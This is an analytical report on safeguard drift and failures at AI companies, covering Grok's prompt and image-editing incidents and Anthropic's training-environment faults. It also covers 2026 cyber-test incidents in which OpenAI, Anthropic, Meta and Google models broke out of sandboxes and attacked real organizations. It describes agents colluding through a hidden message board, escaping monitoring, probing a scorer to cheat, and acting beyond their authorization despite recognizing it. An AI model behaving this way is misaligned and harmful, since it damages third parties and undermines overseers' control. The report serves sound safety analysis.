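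AI companies have many places like the test tenant. Evaluation clusters and research environments have no customers, so nobody outside the company complains when their protections are out of date, yet they may be connected to important systems. OpenAI said that before its July 2026 incident, many of its research workloads shared one credential for an internal software store, which also had a vulnerable legacy endpoint. Public products can have old parts too. In 2025, an outdated code path contributed to a failure of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

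### Drift under heavy checking

Facebook's experience gives some idea of how many errors get through when a company checks its settings carefully. In 2015, according to Tang and colleagues, thousands of engineers changed the site's configuration thousands of times a day. Before a change reached production, software checked it against fixed rules and another engineer reviewed it like code. Changes to what users see also went through automated sandbox tests. A tool then ran a canary test, trying the change on, say, 20 servers and then on a cluster of thousands before releasing it everywhere.

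Even so, 16% of high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration, according to *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)* by Continuous Delivery 2.0. Some came from typos, some from errors that appeared only under heavy load, and some from valid settings that exposed faults in the code. In one case, a change failed a canary test, but an engineer went ahead with it anyway, which caused crashes.

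It's hard to know whether 16% is a lot. *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021), a software engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, suggests that configuration may feature in so many incidents simply because people change it so often. To judge how risky configuration changes are, we would need the number of incidents per change for both configuration and code.

*Facebook Configuration Management*, from Continuous Delivery 2.0, reports that about half of Facebook's configuration changes altered only one or two lines, and that only one or two people had ever edited most settings. A one-line change doesn't look dangerous to a reviewer, and if the two people who understand a setting move to other jobs, nobody may remember why it was set that way.

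Most drift is harmless, which makes the harmful changes harder to find. In *Demo*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) introduced 62 changes into a test environment with 847 cloud resources. Only eight affected security, while 34 were routine adjustments to the number of servers. A filter that ranked changes by severity reduced the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. The paper reports this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 88%, and eight cases are too few for either percentage to be reliable. The filter missed a change to the software version that a cloud function ran on, because its rules ranked such changes as medium severity.

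A filter built for servers would probably do worse on AI safeguards unless someone wrote rules specifically for those safeguards. The threshold at which a classifier blocks a request is stored as a number in a file, and a generic rule would not rank it above hundreds of other numbers.

### Differences between safeguards and server settings

The mechanisms of drift are much the same at AI companies, because AI safeguards run on the same kinds of cloud infrastructure and the people who maintain them are under the same pressure. Two features of Facebook's system also apply directly to AI companies.

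Facebook controlled its monitoring through configuration, which determined what data to collect, what counted as an anomaly and whom to alert. A bad configuration change could therefore disable the alarm that should have reported it. The same could happen to a monitor for AI agents.

Facebook's servers also kept a local copy of their settings so they could keep running if the distribution system failed. This makes sense for a website, where old settings are usually better than an outage, but it is more doubtful for a safeguard. If a company updates a classifier after discovering a jailbreak, a server with the old copy will keep serving users normally without the fix.

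The methods for catching drift carry over less well. A canary test compares measurements from servers with the new settings to those from servers with the old ones. Facebook might, for example, reject a change if people clicked on fewer things. If a change accidentally removed a classifier from a chatbot, responses would probably become slightly faster and refusals rarer, so the usual measurements of a product's health would look better. The company would have to add a test that sends the chatbot something the classifier is supposed to block.

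Emergency safeguards are harder still to check in normal use. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* points out that many programs don't check their failure-handling settings at startup, because those settings aren't needed yet. Errors in them stay hidden until something else goes wrong. A setting that stops a training job when a model reaches the internet could likewise be wrong for a year without affecting any runs, and nobody would know until a model reached the internet and the job kept running.

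An AI safeguard can also weaken while its settings stay the same. A probe may stop working properly after a model update, and a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a more capable successor. In both cases, a configuration scan would show no departure from the baseline. The baseline for an AI surface therefore has to include the model version each safeguard was tested with, and a new model should put the safeguard's approval in doubt even if the settings haven't changed.

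The last difference is how easily a company can undo a mistake. An engineer can usually fix a wrong server setting by restoring the old value. If a wrong setting has affected a training run, correcting it does not remove what the model has already learned from the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the weights. It could do this because it noticed in time and had kept that version.

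### Anthropic's frozen training environments

The most detailed public evidence of drift inside an AI company comes from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments. Each combines a task, the tools a model can use and the software that scores its attempts. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated reviews flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and staff could no longer filter out or fix all the faults.

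The misconfigurations behind the accidental training on chains of thought were discovered in the same period. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group of staff rebuilt the underlying software while the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification, with technical measures to make accidental training on chains of thought less likely. The company also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

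During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them. The faults included broken tasks, scoring that a model could cheat, and misconfigurations. Some had probably been there since the environment was written, so the figure doesn't measure drift. It also includes only the faults that Anthropic found. The company says that some flawed environments still get past its checks, and that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Facebook's engineer made much the same mistake with the canary test.

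Still, more than one environment in ten is a high rate for a production system at a company that had monitored its environments for several generations of models. It suggests that the speed of change matters at least as much as the quality of the checks. The freeze worked partly because it prevented new faults while people dealt with the old ones. It was also a sound way to set a new baseline, since Anthropic tested the environments against a specification rather than assuming their current state was correct.

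In one experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models didn't behave this way to the same degree. The flaws were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the experiment shows that bad environments can produce dangerous behavior, but it doesn't show how much a small share of them would contribute. If they contribute even a little, drift in training makes a model more likely to test the sandboxes and monitors around it, which may have drifted too.

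AI agents now make configuration changes as well. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened monitoring while making ordinary code changes. Human approval helps only if the reviewer recognizes that a change affects a safeguard, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic automatically reviews infrastructure code before it takes effect. In August it was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

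## Differences between consumer apps, APIs and cloud platforms

Outsiders can seldom see the protections around an AI company's research systems, but they can test its public products. Several failures in those products show how much a model's behavior depends on the way users access it. Most of the differences between access methods have ordinary commercial causes. A consumer app, an API and a cloud platform serve different customers, and different companies control the safeguards on each.

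### Who controls what

In a consumer app, the developer writes the system prompt and can change it within minutes. API customers write their own prompts, so the developer can't rely on those for safeguards. If the developer learned that its model was giving bad advice about a medicine, it could add a sentence to the app's prompt that afternoon, but products built on the API wouldn't get the fix until it changed its classifiers or retrained the model. A bad edit to the app's prompt would also reach every user of the app at once.

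A consumer app usually has an account behind each conversation. The developer can ask for proof of age, look at what the person requested last week, and suspend anyone who keeps trying to misuse the model. An API account normally belongs to a business, and one access key may carry requests from thousands of the business's users. The developer can't tell whether one of them is 14 unless the business checks and passes the information on. Account history is also less useful, because it can mix together requests from unrelated people and doesn't show when one person has split a harmful task between two businesses' products.

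Age checks can also fail on some routes to content within a single service. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, has been investigating the social network X. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could still, under specific conditions, access pornographic material behind its age gates. X changed its systems after Ofcom raised the problem.

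On a cloud platform, the reseller and the developer divide the work of running safeguards, and the division varies. Microsoft's own staff review flagged content on Azure, for example, while Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires. A customer that moves from a developer's own API to a reseller therefore has to check the safeguards again, even if the model's name is the same.

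Data retention also differs, because some business customers are exempt from it. A classifier can still block their requests as they arrive, but without logs, a company can't find out whether anyone had already used a newly discovered jailbreak, or how many people a broken safeguard affected.

### Grok's prompt change in May 2025

Grok has had an unusually public series of failures, partly because its X account replies publicly when users tag @grok in a post to ask a question. They can also use Grok privately inside X, or through a separate website and app.

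On May 14, 2025, Grok's account began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The behavior lasted a few hours.

xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. In the statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide*, the company dated the change to about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and said it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised extra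 checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.

According to xAI, only the bot's prompt had changed, so people using the same model with a different prompt would presumably have noticed nothing. Safety training didn't prevent the behavior. That isn't very surprising, since developers generally train models to follow the system prompt, and this instruction was placed there, just as the company's own instructions are.

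xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported. Two such changes in about three months point to a problem with permissions. If an employee can put a prompt into production without approval, the review process is only a request.

The company also posted its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This gave outsiders something like a public baseline, which was useful, but it covered only the text in the published files, and the next failure apparently involved instructions from somewhere else.

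### The July 2025 failure upstream of the model

On July 8, 2025, the @grok account praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its replies that evening.

xAI traced the failure to software that runs before the model. In its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company described an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which was independent of the underlying language model. Such software typically combines the user's post and any surrounding conversation with instructions, then sends the result to the model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and remained active for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it brought back deprecated instructions about how to interpret users' posts. xAI said these instructions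 made Grok susceptible to the content of existing posts, including extremist ones.

Another possible cause was a change xAI made to Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, so that the bot would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed that line on the same Tuesday as the antisemitic posts, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025).

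The timing fits xAI's explanation fairly well. The new line was in place for at least a day or so before the upstream update, and the worst posts came after the update. But xAI would have had little reason to remove the line if it had thought it was harmless. The two instructions may also have worked together, with the old code making Grok follow the tone of a thread and the new line making it less likely to hold back. Because xAI reversed both changes at about the same time, outsiders can't separate their effects.

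xAI deleted the deprecated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Publishing it again was sensible, but a reader of the GitHub files could have spotted the "politically incorrect" line beforehand and still known nothing about instructions that other code was adding. To catch those, someone at xAI would have had to inspect the complete text that reached the model, or send the live bot some test posts after the update. A test on the standalone app might well have found nothing wrong.

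### Grok's image editing in January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it undressed them or put them in sexualized positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research that puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

The first restriction came around January 9, when Grok began replying on X that users needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). CNN reporter Gold found that this seemed to apply only when someone tagged Grok in a post. Any user could still click an "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X, and Grok's standalone website and app still offered free image generation.

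Putting the feature behind a payment reduced the number of people who could use it and gave the company a better idea of who they were. It didn't block any particular kind of image, so a paying subscriber could presumably request the same picture as before.

On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* interpreted this as applying to the public account and to all users worldwide. X also said it would block both the account and what it called "Grok in X" from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing for users in places where such images are illegal.

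The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that the changes reportedly didn't extend to the Grok assistant inside X. It added that, according to reports the next morning, users in the UK, France and Belgium could still produce images of real people in swimwear. Matthews (2026) wrote in the *Washington Times* that X had not mentioned the standalone site. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, uploaded a picture of a person to that site and got back an image of them in a bikini. He said the site could produce nudity in ways Grok on X could not.

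| Route to Grok | Around January 9 | Around January 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tagging @grok in a post on X | Paying subscribers only | Editing real people into revealing clothing blocked for everyone |
| "Edit image" button on X | Open to any user | Unclear |
| Grok assistant inside X | Unclear | Location-based block announced; editing block reportedly absent |
| Standalone website and app | Free | Not included in X's announcement; a researcher could still make such images |

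Nine reporters later tested the restrictions by giving Grok a series of prompts. It continued to produce sexualized images even when they warned that the subjects had not consented, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok's public account, however, was no longer producing them in such large numbers, according to a version of the story in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

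The problem on X's public account therefore began by late December and lasted until about mid-January. It lasted longer elsewhere, since Reuters published its results on February 3, and it isn't clear when, or whether, the standalone service received equivalent limits. Starting with the public account was defensible as an emergency measure, because an image posted there can spread immediately. But anyone could make the same image on the website, save it and post it on X.

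X and its critics disagree about whether this was a fault or a choice. Taylor Wessing quoted a statement in Grok's defense that attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts and promised immediate fixes. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. She points to reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The uneven restrictions alone don't show which explanation is right, since a small team in a hurry could easily miss an access route it wanted to protect. But journalists had publicly described the open routes by January 9, so the standalone site's absence from the announcement five days later is hard to explain as an oversight.

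### Regulation that differs by surface

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on January 12, but could not treat every version of Grok the same way. The UK's Online Safety Act broadly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that an image Grok makes in a private conversation is generally outside the Act unless the image is pornographic, Grok searched the internet to make it, or other Grok users can see it. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although it was considering a separate case about the service's age checks.

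The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is investigating whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully when they developed and deployed Grok. The investigation could cover different ways of accessing Grok, because data protection law applies to a photograph of a real person however the user reached the model.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual reports it had published. She divides Grok into three variants and argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The European Commission, which opened its own investigation on January 26, may or may not adopt her reading of the law. But if X could leave an integrated chatbot out of the assessment, its report could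 be accurate about everything it covered and still miss the platform's most dangerous feature.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. It also disclosed new restrictions on Grok in its update, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

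The same model can behave differently depending on where it runs, even when nobody changes a prompt or a policy. In August and September 2025, for example, three bugs at Anthropic affected the quality of Claude's answers, though Anthropic did not report a failure of its safeguards.

Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs it on three kinds of chip, each of which needs its own adjustments. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes strict equivalence standards meant to give users the same quality on every platform.

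The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. (A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.) The bug started on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse, and misrouting peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on August 31. The peak was 0.18% on Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

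The effect on individual users was larger than one would expect from the request figures. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's later messages were likely to go there too. Some users could therefore have repeated problems while others on the same model noticed none.

The second bug was a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From August 25, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (pieces of text) that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The bug did not affect customers on the third-party platforms.

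The third also involved TPUs. A model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method discard the most likely token. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and it unintentionally hid this fault. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The errors that followed varied with seemingly irrelevant details, such as whether a debugging tool was switched on.

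Anthropic's regular benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. The company says Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty server can look healthy on a test that scores only the final answer. Internal privacy controls, which protect users' data, also limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations. The same controls would make a safeguard failure harder to investigate.

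Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the consumer app, the API, the developer console and Claude Code as affected. Anthropic corrected the routing and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. A software engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks of small pieces of code. He noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its output.

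A similar routing error could affect safeguards if, for example, the wrong servers lacked an up-to-date classifier. A small share of misrouted requests would then matter more than it does for quality, because an attacker can keep trying. If a fraction *p* of new conversations reaches an unprotected server and attempts are independent, the chance of reaching one within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 55% for 100 attempts at *p* = 0.8%. With sticky routing, an attacker who reached an unprotected server could probably stay on it for the rest of the task.

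### Comparing an app with its API

A more direct way to measure these differences is to send the same prompts to a model's app and to its API. There is little evidence of this kind. Anthropic found that its model handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai system prompt, but it was testing its own product. Bouchaud compared Grok on two surfaces, but his published remarks don't include the number of attempts.

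The Reuters tests of Grok give some idea of how much data a good comparison needs. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in a first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so chance could explain the whole difference. The results are still enough to establish that Grok often complied.

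Safeguards on two surfaces of a mainstream product would probably differ by much less. If an app refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests and the API refuses 85%, a researcher would need nearly 700 independent prompts on each surface to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Sending the same prompt many times helps measure randomness in the answers, but it doesn't replace a varied set of prompts.

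Even a large study would have trouble identifying why an app and an API behave differently, because the app has a system prompt that the researcher may not be able to see. If the goal is to find out which product is safer, the prompt belongs in the comparison because it is part of the product. A researcher testing whether the app and the API run the same model would instead have to control for the prompt by supplying an identical one through the API, if the developer has published it.

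Compar

isons are also difficult because an app may move a conversation to a different model without making the change obvious, as Fable does on most interfaces when its classifiers block a request. Location and account history can matter too, since X's restrictions on Grok varied by country and subscription. A careful study would use new accounts in one country, alternate between the app and the API over the same hours, and record whatever version information each provides.

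Tests can miss brief failures. A study that tested @grok on July 6, 2025, and again on July 10 would have missed the 16-hour upstream fault. Researchers have reason to prefer the API because a short program can send it thousands of prompts, while testing an app often means working through its interface. The number of prompts can make API results look more complete than they are. An API test could have missed both of Grok's 2025 failures, because both came from instructions that xAI's own software added for the bot on X.

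## Security tests in which AI models reached real systems

During tests of hacking ability run by several AI companies and a government institute in the spring and summer of 2026, AI models got onto the live internet and acted against systems that had nothing to do with the tests. Some of these cases went unnoticed for around three months, whereas Grok's failures happened in public, where journalists and users could document them within hours.

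Most of the tests worked like capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and bring back secret data, called the flag, to prove that it succeeded.

### How OpenAI set up its tests

In July, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular software vulnerability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product, and the other was an internal research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never planned to release it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the eventual attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

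Two of these researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, so the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them.

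Every test agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package store that could fetch packages from the internet. Many research workloads shared a credential for this store, which OpenAI says was "by design". Artifactory also doesn't hide one user's activity from the others.

Besides leaving out the cyber classifiers, OpenAI ran the agents without its production system prompts and auto-review, according to its technical report. It also didn't run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, according to the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was already using such monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its internal coding.

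### Warning signs from May to early July

The events leading to the intrusion began two months earlier, during training. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. The shared credential already let them write to the store, so they didn't need to break into anything.

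By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

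The agents' activity stopped largely on its own. They used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on July 4, and engineers investigating the outage found an administrator account that agents had created. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw it knew about and built a new copy of Artifactory, which also erased the message board. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders who handled the response didn't know about the board or understand why messages between agents mattered, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it on June 27.

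The repair held for at most a few hours of testing. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 UTC on July 7, and OpenAI's timeline shows that agents regained internet access at 00:06.

### The intrusion and its discovery

A new message board appeared on July 8. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the board.

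On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board. Early the next morning, agents extracted some secrets from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they ran their first command on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters. By July 13, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 700 agents joined the attack.

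The attack slowed partly by luck. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the researchers identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an external process killed the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI still did not know that its models were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its models' role after a July 19 alert about a separate attack by agents on its own research infrastructure, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended.

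That alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a research cluster. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realized it was involved. It disclosed this a day later.

### OpenAI's later tests of the missing safeguards

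OpenAI then built an evaluation to test how much difference its usual protections would have made. The evaluation measures how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. With the production harness and system prompt, attempts could fall more than a hundredfold.

It isn't entirely clear which product this refers to. In its blog post, OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness. In the technical report, it names ChatGPT at one point but elsewhere describes preliminary experiments with Codex's harness and prompt, in which the rate could drop to less than 1% of the baseline. The two figures are about the same size, so they may come from one experiment or two similar ones. OpenAI gives no absolute rates or numbers of runs.

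A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into about seven, but that arithmetic could understate or overstate the benefit. Most agents joined after they found messages from others, so the board might never have grown if only a handful had been willing to start. But it took just one agent to find the 14 credentials and one to run the first command on a Hugging Face server. The baseline runs used short, generic prompts, while the Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The result is encouraging mainly because adding that text to a test takes almost no work, although testers would need to check that it didn't make the model too cautious to attempt the exercise.

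OpenAI also replayed some of the transcripts through auto-review, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Its production classifiers would also have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but they would have stopped the test along with the attack, because even an honest attempt at an ExploitGym task involves trying to write an exploit.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, it had improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so replaying it is an easy test. A page also doesn't stop a run by itself. On June 27, staff received a valid alert, correctly identified its source and let the run continue.

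Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these results. The scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with the company didn't cover how well safeguards worked. They thought cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this.

### Competing explanations of the attack

In its technical report, OpenAI blames the combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, which it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The word "rare" is hard to accept because the same three things had occurred together in training by mid-May.

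The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who think 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer and so could have counted some of those tasks as solved.

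OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The longer they could work on a problem, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board. OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow.

Training had also rewarded the wrong behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents also increased, and OpenAI thinks this increase grew out of training them to work in teams. All this evidence comes from OpenAI, since the origins of the behavior in training were also outside the scope of the independent review.

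The agents' reasoning fits that explanation. Many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused, but the participants included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first described them, in July, as looking for test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned a perfect score. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

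The researchers had an AI agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 had some interest in the scorer, and that this was the main motive for around 60. For roughly 30, the main aim was to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers didn't have time to check these judgments closely. If the judgments are roughly right, knowing how lenient the scorer was would probably have led many of the agents to cheat on the test and leave Hugging Face alone.

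The agents got out of the sandbox through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and checking its settings wouldn't have revealed a flaw that Artifactory's developer didn't know about. But the first message board didn't depend on any flaw. By July 7, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over Artifactory once, yet it put a new copy of the same software in the same position. Fixing one vulnerability was unlikely to stop thousands of agents looking for another.

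The response was probably the easiest thing to change. OpenAI had opportunities to understand the problem in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the technical report's statement that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post uses the stronger "should have". Still, stopping the run in June might only have delayed the intrusion, since OpenAI stopped its tests in July and resumed them after about two days. The responders needed to recognize that agents with separate tasks were cooperating, and that patching Artifactory wouldn't change that.

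The agents seem to have looked for a way out because of both their tasks and their training. They had two months to get good at finding one because monitors were missing and escalation was poor.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched for similar behavior in its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The low rate, about one run in 23,500, helps explain why nobody had noticed. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach when it published its findings hadn't noticed either.

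All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a security company that several AI developers use. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet, although Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

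Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

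An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That is fair in comparison with OpenAI's case, where the agents had to find new flaws to get out, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open. The description is less convincing for the four Opus runs, because correcting the model's false belief about its situation didn't change what it did. Anthropic is cautious about the apparent improvement in its newer models because it has only three incidents to go on and they weren't a controlled comparison.

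The models had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic usually uses against misuse. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior. The claim is very likely true, but it has the same limitation as OpenAI's finding about classifiers. Anthropic's public cyber classifiers fire on ordinary capability tests, so they would probably have blocked these exercises before any real company was involved.

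### One contractor and four AI companies

Irregular's tests also led to incidents at other companies. In early August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during one of these tests, after being given internet access by mistake. The site had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise, much as in Anthropic's Opus case.

A day later, Meta said one of its models had also hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) attributed the problem to an error by Meta's testing partner. A Meta spokesperson named the partner in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), citing a report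 by The Information, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta has said little about which safeguards were running.

In three cases in May, Google's Gemini model got into protected systems by guessing passwords or using credentials it had found in a public repository. Each time, it stopped after determining that it had reached a real company. Google knew about the cases in July but, as Willison noted, disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The public count of such incidents therefore depends on who looks for them and who decides to publish.

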